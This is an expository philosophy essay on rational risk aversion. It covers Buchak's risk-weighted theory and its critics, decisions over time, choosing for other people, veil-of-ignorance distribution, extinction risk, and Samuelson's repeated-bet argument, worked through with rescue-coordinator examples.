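Buchak's argument is about what it takes to pursue an end. A person's utilities represent how much she wants each outcome, and her probabilities represent how likely she thinks it is. Buchak argues that the person must also settle how much a guaranteed minimum should count against a chance of something better, and that her desires and beliefs don't settle this for her. Someone who maximises expected utility has settled it by weighting each possible gain by its probability. That is one attitude to risk among others, and Buchak sees no inconsistency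 in a person who has the same desires and beliefs but gives the worst case more weight.

The risk function r(p) = p² allows both of the common choices. If $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million has a value of x, the sure million scores 1 and the 99% gamble scores 0.9801 + 0.01(x − 1), so the sure million ranks higher if x is below 2.99. The 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.01x and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121, so the 10% chance ranks higher if x is above 1.21. Anyone with this risk function who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million will therefore choose as most people do, but someone who values it five times as much will take the 99% gamble.

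Buchak keeps a weaker version of the sure-thing principle that applies only when all the options rank the events in the same order from worst to best. Allais's options don't meet this condition, because ticket 100 is worse than tickets 1–89 in the 99% gamble but better than them in the 11% chance of $1 million. She also keeps the rule that one should not choose an act if another does better whatever happens.

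This argument shows that a person's desires and beliefs don't determine the weighting, but a further requirement of rationality still could, so the argument doesn't refute the sure-thing principle. The principle's defenders think they have found that requirement, but they need an independent reason to impose it. The most popular reason concerns choices made over time.

### A rescue decided in two steps

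Return to the rescue in which Accident 2 offers a 60% chance of saving three people, and an urgent call has an 80% chance of diverting the team to a third accident, where it is certain to save one. Now suppose the coordinator with r(p) = p² can also wait to learn whether the call is coming. Waiting puts nobody at risk, and it gives the crew time to treat an injured walker, a benefit she values at 0.05 of a life. She has four plans:

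| Plan | If the call comes (80%) | If no call comes (20%) | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now for Accident 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave now for Accident 2 | 1 | 60% chance of 3, otherwise 0 | 0.875 |
| Wait, then Accident 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Wait, then Accident 2 | 1.05 | 60% chance of 3.05, otherwise 0.05 | 0.925 |

Her favourite plan is to wait and then send the team to Accident 1. But if no call comes, she will face a choice between saving one person for certain and a 60% chance of saving three. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, plus 0.05 for the walker, so she will want to send the team to Accident 2.

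What happens next depends on how she makes decisions over time. If she is naïve, she takes the first step of whichever plan she currently likes best and ignores what she will want later. She waits, changes her mind and ends up following a plan that she ranked below leaving at once. A naïve chooser will even accept a loss to end up back where she started. Suppose the team already has orders for Accident 2, and each change of orders does as much harm as losing 0.05 lives. She will change the orders to Accident 1 and, if no call comes, change them back, even though leaving them alone would have been better whatever happened.

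If she is sophisticated, she predicts her later choice and treats it as fixed. She knows that waiting will lead her to choose Accident 2, which scores 0.925, so she sends the team to Accident 1 immediately and scores 1. Yet she could have waited and then sent the team to Accident 1, which would have been better by 0.05 whether or not the call came. Even if there were no walker to treat, she would refuse to wait for the news, though the delay itself would do no harm. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because if no call comes, she will still want to do what she now plans for that case.

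A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. She waits, treats the walker and sends the team to Accident 1, for a score of 1.05. But if no call comes, she must send the team to the accident she then likes less.

Buchak agrees that naïve choice is irrational. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that sophisticated choice is no better, since the sophisticated chooser passes up a better plan that she could have carried out by taking each step of it. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak denies that this plan was available to her. Sophisticated choice makes sense only if a person's later self is like another person, whom she can influence but not control. On that view, she can now choose only whether to wait.

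Buchak supports this by comparing one person at two times with two people. Suppose one coordinator decides whether to wait, and a colleague with the same attitude to risk decides where the team goes afterwards. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, and they end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. On the standard view in game theory, this is unfortunate, but neither is irrational. Buchak thinks the same holds for one person's earlier and later selves.

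That may mean that no individual self is irrational, but the walker still goes untreated. Buchak allows that one person's decisions over time may have a unity that the decisions of separate people lack. If they do, the resolute response is more convincing. She concedes that her theory cannot be combined with both sophisticated choice and the view that rationality governs a whole sequence of decisions, so anyone who insists on both has to reject her theory.

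Briggs also raises a practical problem. An expected utility maximiser can break up a complicated decision by valuing each branch separately. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. An expected utility maximiser can use a single number to represent everything that might happen if the yogurt is cursed. Buchak replies that her theory permits this too, as long as every outcome in one branch is worse than every outcome in the other, and here any cursed yogurt is worse than any uncursed one. The coordinator's decision doesn't meet that condition. If no call comes, the team may save three people or nobody, and the one person it saves if the call comes falls between the two. She therefore has to consider the rest of the plan before she can decide what to do if no call comes.

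### Redescribing the outcomes

In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, Richard Pettigrew offers a way to reconcile the sure-thing principle with the common choices. He attaches utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it. Saving three people by a gamble and saving them for certain are then different outcomes, which can have different utilities.

Pettigrew finds the new utility by multiplying the old one by the weight that Buchak's theory gives the outcome, then dividing by the outcome's probability. The gamble in the original Accident 2 has a 50% chance of saving three. If r(p) = p², saving the three gets a weight of 0.25, so its utility changes from 3 to 3 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 1.5. Saving nobody has a utility of 0 either way. The gamble's expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the same as its score under Buchak's theory. The same conversion works for every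 act, so Pettigrew's version of expected utility theory permits exactly the preferences that Buchak's theory permits.

Buchak had objected that strategies of this kind confuse means with ends, because a gamble is a way of getting what one wants and not part of it. Pettigrew answers that many people think a death is worse if they do the killing than if someone else does, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. If the act can affect the value of the outcome in that case, he sees no reason why a gamble cannot do so too. An outcome's value when it is certain comes closest to the value of the outcome itself.

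Buchak found another flaw, that the new utilities depend on where one puts zero. Suppose the coordinator also counts two bystanders who are safe whatever she does. This adds 2 to the score of every option, so her choices stay the same. But the gamble's outcomes now have ordinary utilities of 2 and 5 instead of 0 and 3. Pettigrew's conversion multiplies the utility of the failed rescue by 1.5, giving 3, and that of the successful rescue by 0.5, giving 2.5. The failed rescue now has the higher converted utility, though nobody's preferences have changed. Buchak found the same flaw in an example of Pettigrew's, where the best of four outcomes gets the lowest converted utility, but not if one first subtracts 3 from all the original utilities.

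The conversion therefore produces the right choices without measuring how good a person thinks each outcome is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refining outcomes may also require the theory to include preferences about impossible things, such as being certain to save three people as the lucky result of a gamble. Pettigrew fixes the new utilities with a formula, which prevents expected utility theory from fitting any behaviour at all, but the formula contains Buchak's risk function. He and Buchak agree that the coordinator who picks Accident 1 is rational, but they describe her differently.

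In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley identify another premise that one could reject, which they call Chance Neutrality. It holds that once it is settled whether something is true, its earlier chance of being true should not matter. Once the three people are safe, a coordinator who obeys it will not care whether their chance of rescue had been 50% or 99%. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that if she also matches her beliefs to the known chances, a 50% chance of a good must be worth half as much to her as the good itself. Someone who wants to be averse to risk while still maximising expected desirability can therefore deny Chance Neutrality.

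### Preferences and estimates

Pettigrew also argues that expected utility maximisers estimate the value of their acts more accurately. Buchak illustrates the argument with a coin toss. A person can bet on heads or on tails, each of which pays 100 units of utility if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, or decline to bet and receive 50. A risk-neutral person values all three options at 50. A risk-averse person whose risk function is r(p) = p² values each bet at only 25. If the coin lands heads, the bets are worth 100 and 0. The risk-neutral person's squared errors then add up to 5,000 and the risk-averse person's to 6,250, and the totals are the same if it lands tails. So the risk-averse person's valuations, taken together, are further from the truth however the coin lands.

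She doesn't choose badly as a result. She declines to bet, and neither bet would leave her better off on both heads and tails. Her estimates aren't all less accurate either, since 25 is closer than 50 to the value of a losing bet. Her total is worse because squaring makes an error of 75 count for much more than one of 50. Buchak replies that a risk-averse person doesn't mind all errors equally, because she cares more about being right when things turn out badly. Pettigrew's way of adding up the errors assumes that she shouldn't.

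Buchak's more basic reply is that valuing an act is different from forecasting its results. The coordinator can correctly estimate that sending the team to Accident 2 would save 1.5 people on average, and still give that option a score of 0.75. She denies that she must prefer whichever act has the higher estimate, and a critic who insists that she must is assuming the conclusion. Buchak grants that her view has a drawback. Many people find it natural to think of a rational chooser as someone trying to estimate accurately how much good each act will do, and anyone who accepts her theory has to give up that picture.

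Some philosophers have concluded that it is irrational to turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Stefánsson (2018) similarly objects that the strongest argument for this conclusion depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should already doubt.

### Weights that belong to outcomes

One can reject the sure-thing principle without accepting Buchak's theory. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences but that Buchak's theory violates a condition worth keeping, called Betweenness. Under Betweenness, someone who finds two options equally good should find a coin toss between them just as good.

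The coordinator with r(p) = p² fails this test by a wide margin. She is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 57.7% chance of saving three. Tossing a coin to choose between them would give a 50% chance of saving one, a 28.9% chance of saving three and a 21.1% chance of saving nobody. She values the coin toss at only 0.79, against 1 for either option alone. She can't explain this just by saying that the toss removes the guarantee of saving someone, because the 57.7% gamble has no guarantee either and she values it as much as the certain rescue.

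Williamson and Bottomley defend an existing theory, weighted-linear utility, on a new interpretation. In its standard form, each outcome x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and the value of an act is:

[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] ÷ [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. A risk-averse person gives worse outcomes more weight. Suppose saving nobody has a weight of 3, saving one a weight of 1.5 and saving three a weight of 1, with utility equal to the number of lives saved. The 50% chance of saving three is then worth 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the coordinator picks Accident 1. She becomes indifferent when the chance rises to 60%, and a coin toss between that gamble and the certain rescue also scores 1.

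Because the weights belong to outcomes rather than positions in a ranking, a person's caution can also vary with the stakes. Under the ranking-based theory, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the number of lives saved, a coordinator who needs a 58% chance of saving three people before she will give up saving one for certain also needs a 58% chance of saving 3,000 before she will give up saving 1,000. Williamson and Bottomley object that risk should not have to matter in the same way for loose change and for millions of dollars.

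The objection about choices over time also applies to their theory. Suppose the chance of saving the three is 59%. With the weights above, the coordinator picks Accident 1 if a diverted team would save one person, by 1 to 0.994, but Accident 2 if the urgent call would be a false alarm, by 0.128 to 0.111. In the false-alarm case, once she learns that no call is coming, she switches to Accident 1, by 1 to 0.973. Like Buchak's coordinator, she has to choose between the sophisticated and the resolute response.

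It is also uncertain how much intuition supports Betweenness. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that people in experiments often violate it, though less systematically when the mixture is presented as a two-stage gamble. A norm can be correct even if people often violate it, but anyone who takes the popularity of Allais's choices as evidence against the sure-thing principle has to explain why these violations aren't evidence against Betweenness.

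### How much a permissive theory permits

Theories with a risk function count more patterns of choice as rational than orthodox theory does, as Stefánsson and Bradley observe, but they don't permit everything. Under Buchak's theory, a person's preferences can't run in a circle, and she needs a definite probability for every event, which rules out the common choices with Ellsberg's urn. A single risk function must also fit all her preferences, so she can't be cautious about one rescue and bold about the next merely because she feels like it.

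Buchak's formal conditions on the risk function are weak enough to allow extreme attitudes, even maximin. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on her book describes the function as continuous and increasing. If that means strictly increasing, it excludes maximin but very little else. The function r(p) = p²⁰⁰ meets this stricter condition, and a coordinator who used it would save one person for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving three. A coordinator who used the 200th root of p would take even a 1% chance of saving three over saving one for certain.

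Expected utility theory, on the formal reading, is hardly stricter. A coordinator who gives saving one person a utility of 0.995 and saving three a utility of 1 will also refuse the 99% chance of saving three, and her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. To exclude her, we would have to say that utility measures how good an outcome is, or that reasonable caution has limits beyond those required by consistency. Buchak's theory is about choosing means to one's own ends, but most people who object to abandoning a certain rescue for a 1% chance would say that the coordinator had no right to take that risk with someone else's life, rather than that she had been inconsistent.

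## Taking risks on behalf of other people

If rationality allows many attitudes to risk, a person choosing for herself can use her own. But someone choosing for another person has to decide whose attitude to use, even if they both agree on how likely and how good each outcome is.

### A doctor and an unconscious patient

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma describes two treatments for a life-threatening condition. With Treatment 1, the patient is certain to lose two years of life. With Treatment 2, he has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none. He values every year equally. Treatment 2 leads to an average loss of 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A patient with r(p) = p² would find Treatment 2 as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain, and would choose Treatment 1. Now suppose the patient is unconscious and a doctor must choose for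 him.

Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk the doctor should use. On the first, the doctor may use any rationally permissible attitude, including her own. On the second, she must use one particular attitude for every patient. On the third, she must defer to the patient's attitude if she knows it, and otherwise make her best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out.

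If a doctor may act on any permissible attitude to risk, the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. A cautious doctor gives him Treatment 1, a risk-neutral colleague gives him Treatment 2, and neither does anything wrong. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends part of this freedom. He thinks a doctor can reasonably be more cautious for a patient than the patient would be for himself, because she will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma replies that if the doctor's own distress counts, she is no longer choosing purely for the patient. And if she may choose the attitude, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than the patient but not bolder.

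Requiring the doctors to share one attitude to risk would make them agree, but they would have to ignore the patient's own attitude. If they must be risk-neutral, he gets Treatment 2 even if he has told his family that he would give up two years to avoid any chance of losing 18. Health economists often take a similar approach with patients who may not be risk-neutral. They measure how much people value a year in various states of health, usually without asking about gambles, and then calculate the expected number of quality-adjusted life-years, which amounts to being risk-neutral on the patients' behalf.

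Under deference, the patient gets Treatment 1 because of his remark to his family. One argument for deference is that a cautious person and a bold one have different interests when outcomes are uncertain, even if they agree on the value of every outcome. Another is that overriding the patient's attitude to risk fails to respect his autonomy.

Thoma argues that the case for deference depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose the doctor gives the patient Treatment 2, and the patient is lucky and loses nothing. If he values safety for its own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows, the doctor has still deprived him of something he wanted. If his caution is only his way of pursuing a long life, as Buchak holds, he has got everything he wanted. In that case, deferring to him would not have served his ends any better, and the only remaining argument for deference is the one from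 autonomy.

Thoma has doubts about that argument too. Someone may always pick the left of two identical heads of lettuce, but a friend who shops for him does not wrong him by picking the one on the right. Attitudes to risk may matter more than that habit, since they may be part of a person's character or a resolution he has made. Even so, a cautious person might want someone bolder to act for him. Deference is most plausible when the doctor is making a decision that would normally be the patient's, especially if the patient left instructions. Thoma cites a meta-analysis that found little relation between what people choose for others and what they predict those others would choose. So in practice people don't seem to follow a strong norm of deference.

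### When nobody knows what the patient would want

Often the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) proposes that we use a person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as if they had the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may have consistent preferences, but Buchak thinks this attitude is unreasonable because it gives the worst case too much importance.

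Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will do nothing for a spasm, leaving him in moderate pain, and will slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. She thinks you should give him ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because you don't know that he would accept the risk of intense pain.

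Buchak defends this by asking what you could say to him afterwards. If you use ice and it was a spasm, you can explain that heat might have caused intense pain. If you use heat and it was a pulled muscle, it sounds irresponsible to reply that ice would have missed a chance of relief. She concludes that a bad result needs a stronger justification than a good one, so the default should not be risk neutrality. But someone who does fairly well and could have done better can also ask for an explanation, so the default should not be maximin either.

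The principle can require a lot of caution. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Buchak's suggestion that caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. At that ratio, a 50% chance of a benefit gets a weight of one sixth. A doctor who knew nothing about her patient's attitude to risk would have to choose a certain five more years of life for him over an even chance of 29 more years or none, even though the gamble offers 14.5 years on average.

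Buchak thinks that if most people would take a risk but a sizeable minority would not, the majority's willingness does not justify taking it for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. So if eight out of ten patients would gamble on the 29 years, a doctor who cannot tell which eight must refuse the gamble for all ten. She thinks taste is different, because if most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance whose tastes you don't know.

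Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that there is no principled reason to take complaints about too much risk more seriously than complaints about too little. Buchak tries to give such a reason with her point about justification, but she assumes that bad results matter more than their probabilities warrant, which a risk-neutral critic denies.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suspect that cases like the painful shoulder appeal to us for another reason, which is that we should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. The two explanations have different implications for gifts. Giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash can't hurt him, and it seems fine even though he might be risk-averse. This is a problem for Buchak's principle as she states it, because her principle isn't limited to harms. A rule about consent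 doesn't help the doctor with the unconscious patient, however, because the patient can't consent to either treatment and either may shorten his life.

### From one stranger to a whole society

Buchak also uses her principle to argue about how a society should distribute benefits. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both approached this problem by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Choosing a distribution is then like choosing a gamble.

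Harsanyi assumed that each person behind the veil would give herself an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility, which means picking the distribution with the highest average welfare. Rawls denied that she could assign probabilities, and thought she would use maximin and so pick the distribution in which the worst-off group does best. Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal chances and his assumption that we can compare different people's welfare, but she replaces expected utility with her own theory, under which people with different attitudes to risk might choose different distributions. Since the choice is about other people's shares as well as one's own, she gives everyone the attitude to risk that we should use when choosing for strangers.

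Suppose a society has two members, with welfare of 1 and 9. Someone with an equal chance of being either is sure of getting at least 1 and has a 50% chance of getting 8 more. If r(p) = p², this prospect is worth 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 to her. A society where both members have 4 is worth 4 to her, so she prefers it, although its average welfare is 4 rather than 5.

| Shares | Average (Harsanyi) | Worst-off person (Rawls) | Score with r(p) = p² (Buchak) |
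|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 11 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

However, she would accept shares of 3 and 11, which maximin rules out. With r(p) = p², the worse-off person's welfare counts three times as much as the better-off person's. Buchak calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. On this view, people who are worse off than others get priority, but inequality is not bad in itself.

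Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person. When I gamble, both the possible gain and the possible loss are mine, but a policy may make one person worse off to benefit another. Buchak answers that people may take more risk than the default in their own lives, but nobody may impose the equivalent trade-off on other people. She thinks this also explains a finding by Erik Nord. When his subjects evaluated distributions of health, they counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

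Her conclusion depends on which attitude to risk is the default. If the default were risk neutrality, reasoning behind the veil would lead back to Harsanyi's view. If it were the typical attitude of actual people, who tend to overweight small chances of both very good and very bad results, the best off and the worst off would both get extra weight. So anyone who rejects the cautious default for the unconscious patient has little reason to accept it behind the veil.

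Buchak has also argued in the other direction, from distribution to risk, by treating a patient's possible futures as if they were different people with competing claims. Thoma points out that using this to support the veil argument would be circular, because the veil argument derives the right distribution from the right attitude to risk. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) again argued that the problems of risk and distribution are tightly connected, and presented a general form for a principle about taking risks for others that allows several specific versions. Such a connection doesn't by itself favour caution, because a utilitarian can accept it and be neutral about both risk and inequality.

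### Who bears the risk

A different complaint about expected utility is that it ignores how people share a risk. Exactly one person suffers whether we let a harm fall on Ann for certain or toss a coin between her and Bob. A chooser who looks only at the total harm will therefore be indifferent, even if they are risk-averse. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ann a chance of escaping the harm.

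Ann's and Bob's own attitudes to risk don't explain why we would prefer a coin toss to harming Ann for certain. Let escaping the harm be worth 1, and suppose both weight a probability p of escaping by r(p) = p². The toss is then worth 0.25 to each of them, for a total of 0.5. If Ann is harmed for certain, her prospects are worth 0 and Bob's are worth 1, for a total of 1. Adding up their prospects therefore favours harming Ann. To prefer the toss, we have to care about how the prospects are distributed, perhaps by giving priority to whoever has the worst. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens finds several such concerns about distribution, in examples including drug allocation and breast-cancer screening, and shows that two of them sometimes conflict.

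The rescue coordinator can't decide by asking the victims about their attitudes to risk. All four will die unless the team comes, so each wants it to come, however cautious or bold they are.

Suppose instead that the four had to agree on a policy before knowing who would be where. Each would have a 25% chance of surviving if the team went to Accident 1 and a 37.5% chance if it went to Accident 2. Each person either lives or dies, so even a very cautious person should prefer the better chance. The same reasoning favours changing lanes. Three people who don't know which of them will be the pedestrian each have a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and about a 0.07% chance if it changes. A coordinator who picks Accident 1 is therefore being cautious about the number of people saved, which no single victim gains or loses, and the victims would not have had that caution on their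 own behalf.

### Combining many people's attitudes

When a choice affects a group, it matters whether we are cautious about total welfare or about each person's prospects. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, suggests combining everyone's attitudes to risk into one risk function, perhaps with extra weight for the more cautious, and applying it to total welfare. The alternative is to value each person's prospects using her own risk function and then combine the results.

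In his working paper, Mogensen (2022) gives a case in which these methods disagree. Afryea and Beom-seok both have r(p) = p². They can each have welfare of 5, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total is certain to be 10 without the toss and 11 with it, so the toss is better on Pettigrew's method. But the toss is worth only r(0.5) × 11 = 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather have 5.

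Mogensen's other case, which uses the prizes from Allais's lottery, rules out the unequal result of the toss as the source of the trouble. In one arrangement, Afryea gets the sure million and Beom-seok gets the 10% chance of $5 million. In the other, Afryea gets the 99% gamble and Beom-seok gets the 11% chance of $1 million. If they have the usual preferences, both prefer the first arrangement. But whichever ticket comes up, the two arrangements pay out the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is, and not about who gets what, must therefore be indifferent between them.

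Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means choosing what they both prefer, and that the reason to do so must be something like respect for their authority over their own lives, rather than better outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar example. If a policy-maker burdened a third person to provide the arrangement the other two preferred, it would be hard to justify the burden to him, because the results would be just as good without it. They think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect their best interests.

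In a reply that Mogensen discusses, Pettigrew says that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, and that morality may settle the rest. Mogensen answers that in the lottery case the two arrangements score the same under every risk function. Appealing to the risk function that Afryea and Beom-seok share therefore doesn't justify giving them the arrangement that neither wants. This seems right as an account of respect, though a utilitarian can accept the account and deny that she owes them that kind of respect.

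### People who may never exist

Mogensen thinks that respecting attitudes to risk becomes harder still when a choice affects who will be born, as decisions about the distant future do. To work out what a gamble is worth to Afryea, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome. If she doesn't exist in some of them, she has no welfare there, so the gamble has no definite worth for her.

Mogensen considers several ways round this. We could count only the people who will exist whatever happens, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future. We could say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero, but he finds giving them any level of welfare as incredible as giving logic a temperature. Or we could first work out what each possible population's prospects are worth to its members, assuming that population exists, and then apply the risk function to the results.

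Mogensen's working paper includes a counterexample to the last proposal. There are three equally likely situations, and everyone has r(p) = p².

| Option | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, the other two 0 | Beom-seok 10, Afryea 0 | 6.67 |
| H | same as G | same as G | Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1, Afryea 0 | 4.56 |

H differs from G only in that Csaba also exists in situation 3, with a life worth living, yet H gets a much lower score. Under H the same three people exist in situations 2 and 3, so the method treats these situations as a single gamble that each of them faces. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth only 2.5 to them. Under G each situation has a different population, so once we assume that a particular population exists, its members face no risk.

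Mogensen says he knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies, but he does not prove that none is possible.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can affect which attitudes people will have. Suppose you could have a child in your turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. Or you could wait until your thirties and have a different child, who would be certain of a satisfied life but would grow up to love risk. If you must adopt the attitude of whoever your choice affects, you will have chosen wrongly either way, because the first child's attitude favours the certainty you would have had by waiting, and the second child's favours the gamble you turned down.

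### Risk aversion and human extinction

Buchak infers from her principle about strangers that decisions mainly affecting future people, such as those about climate change, should be very risk-averse, since we don't know what those people's attitudes to risk will be. Pettigrew asks what risk aversion implies for utilitarians who think preventing human extinction should be a top priority. He simplifies the future to four possibilities and measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

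| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering it increases expected value by about a billion happy years, mainly because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one.

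Applying r(p) = p² to the same figures changes the result. The weight of the long miserable future roughly doubles, to 2 in 10 million, while that of the long happy future falls to 1 in 10 billion, so misery dominates the calculation. Making extinction less likely also makes the long miserable future slightly more likely, so the donor does best by making extinction more likely. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the utilitarian assumptions behind it, and remains agnostic himself.

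Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very risk-averse donor need not work towards extinction. She could try to prevent whatever would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good ones is better than shifting it to extinction. They also doubt that humanity would die out voluntarily. Other ways of hastening extinction, such as building weapons for a future war, might make a long miserable future more likely. These claims are partly empirical, and they would not help a donor who had only the options in Pettigrew's model.

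Mogensen objects to the idea that respect for future people's attitudes to risk requires the donor to be risk-averse. But Pettigrew also considers a view that doesn't rely on this idea, on which each person should use her own attitude to risk in moral choices, just as she does in choices about her own life. On that view, two utilitarians who agree about every value and probability may be morally required to give to opposite causes only because one is more cautious than the other.

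## Whether the nature of the chooser can justify an attitude to risk

If two donors who agree about every value and probability may still have to support opposite causes, something should entitle each of them to her own attitude to risk. That could be her situation. An insurance company can take risks that would be foolish for a household, and a surgeon who will have to face the family may be more careful than a committee that won't. People and machines often differ in these ways. One program may make thousands of choices, and nobody can sensibly blame it when one goes wrong.

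### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He would lose money on the series only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.04%.

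The rescue coordinator faces the same bet in lives. Compared with Accident 1, sending the team to Accident 2 saves two more people if it succeeds and one fewer if it fails, at even odds. Thoma imagines an official who must settle a hundred such rescues at once, and another who must settle 100,000 lane changes, with the same choice each time. If the cases are independent, the risky policies compare with the safe ones as follows:

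| Risky policy | Average result | Safe policy | Chance that the risky policy does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident 2, 100 times | 150 saved | 100 saved for certain | 0.04% |
| Accident 2 at a 34% chance, 100 times | 102 saved | 100 saved for certain | 46% |
| Change lanes, 100,000 times | 200 deaths | 300 deaths on average | 0.01% |

Thoma gives a looser limit of 0.5% for the first row. For the lane case, she uses a threshold of 250 deaths. Changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of causing more deaths than that, and staying has about a 0.14% chance of causing fewer. The second figure is slightly above the 0.1% limit she states. She concludes that choosing the safe policy in either case would be unreasonably risk-averse.

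A hundred repetitions are not always enough. In the 34% variant, the risky policy saves an average of only 0.02 more lives per rescue, and it would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring its chance of doing worse down to 1%.

The near certainty that a policy will do better is also not a sufficient reason to choose it. Samuelson shows that always picking whichever of two options is more likely to leave you better off can rank options in a circle. Suppose plan A saves ten people for certain. Plan B has a 51% chance of saving eleven and otherwise saves nobody, while plan C has a 51% chance of saving nine and otherwise saves thirty. B will probably do better than A, and A better than C. But C does better than B unless B saves eleven and C saves nine, so C has a 74% chance of doing better if the two outcomes are independent. Anyone arguing from repetition therefore has to consider how much is gained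 and lost as well as how often.

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. If the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth, he would also refuse the hundredth bet after making 99. He should therefore prefer a package of 99 bets to a package of 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

Few people would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, as the condition requires, and the same goes for lives. For example, a coordinator whose utility is the square root of the number of people she saves over her career picks Accident 1 if she has saved nobody. Once she has saved one person, she prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.50, against 1.41 for Accident 1. Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying his theorem to people like her. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers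 With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that Stephen Ross and others later gave examples of expected utility maximisers who would accept many gambles together but refuse each one singly.

A coordinator who meets the condition has to be very strange. Suppose each further life saved adds half as much utility as the one before. She will pick Accident 1 however many people she has already saved, and refuse the package of a hundred gambles. But to her, the 31st life counts for less than a billionth of the first. Zhao classes exponential utility functions like hers as extraordinarily risk-averse. Using a result of Ross's, he argues that anyone less averse will accept a long enough series of independent gambles with positive expected value, provided no single gamble is so large that it outweighs the others.

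Under Buchak's theory, repetition reverses the choice even faster. With r(p) = p², one gamble on Accident 2 is worth 0.75 lives against 1 for certain, and two are worth 1.88 against 2. Three are worth 3.09 against 3, so a coordinator who had to settle just three rescues together would gamble on all of them rather than play safe on all of them. A hundred gambles are worth about 141 lives against 100. The risk function 1 − √(1 − p) favoured staying in lane for the single car, but when it is applied to 100,000 cases together it favours changing lanes, with a score of about −214 against −312 for staying.

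### Whose choices belong together

The official in Thoma's example settles a hundred cases at once. A human coordinator may face such a choice once in her life, but she makes many other risky choices. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) argues that this creates a problem for any theory meant to defend ordinary caution. For example, a commuter with r(p) = p² might choose between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and catching a train that may be early or late. If the utilities match those of the coin bet, she will cycle on both days when she plans two days at a time but take the train on all three when she plans three at a time, although the journeys are the same.

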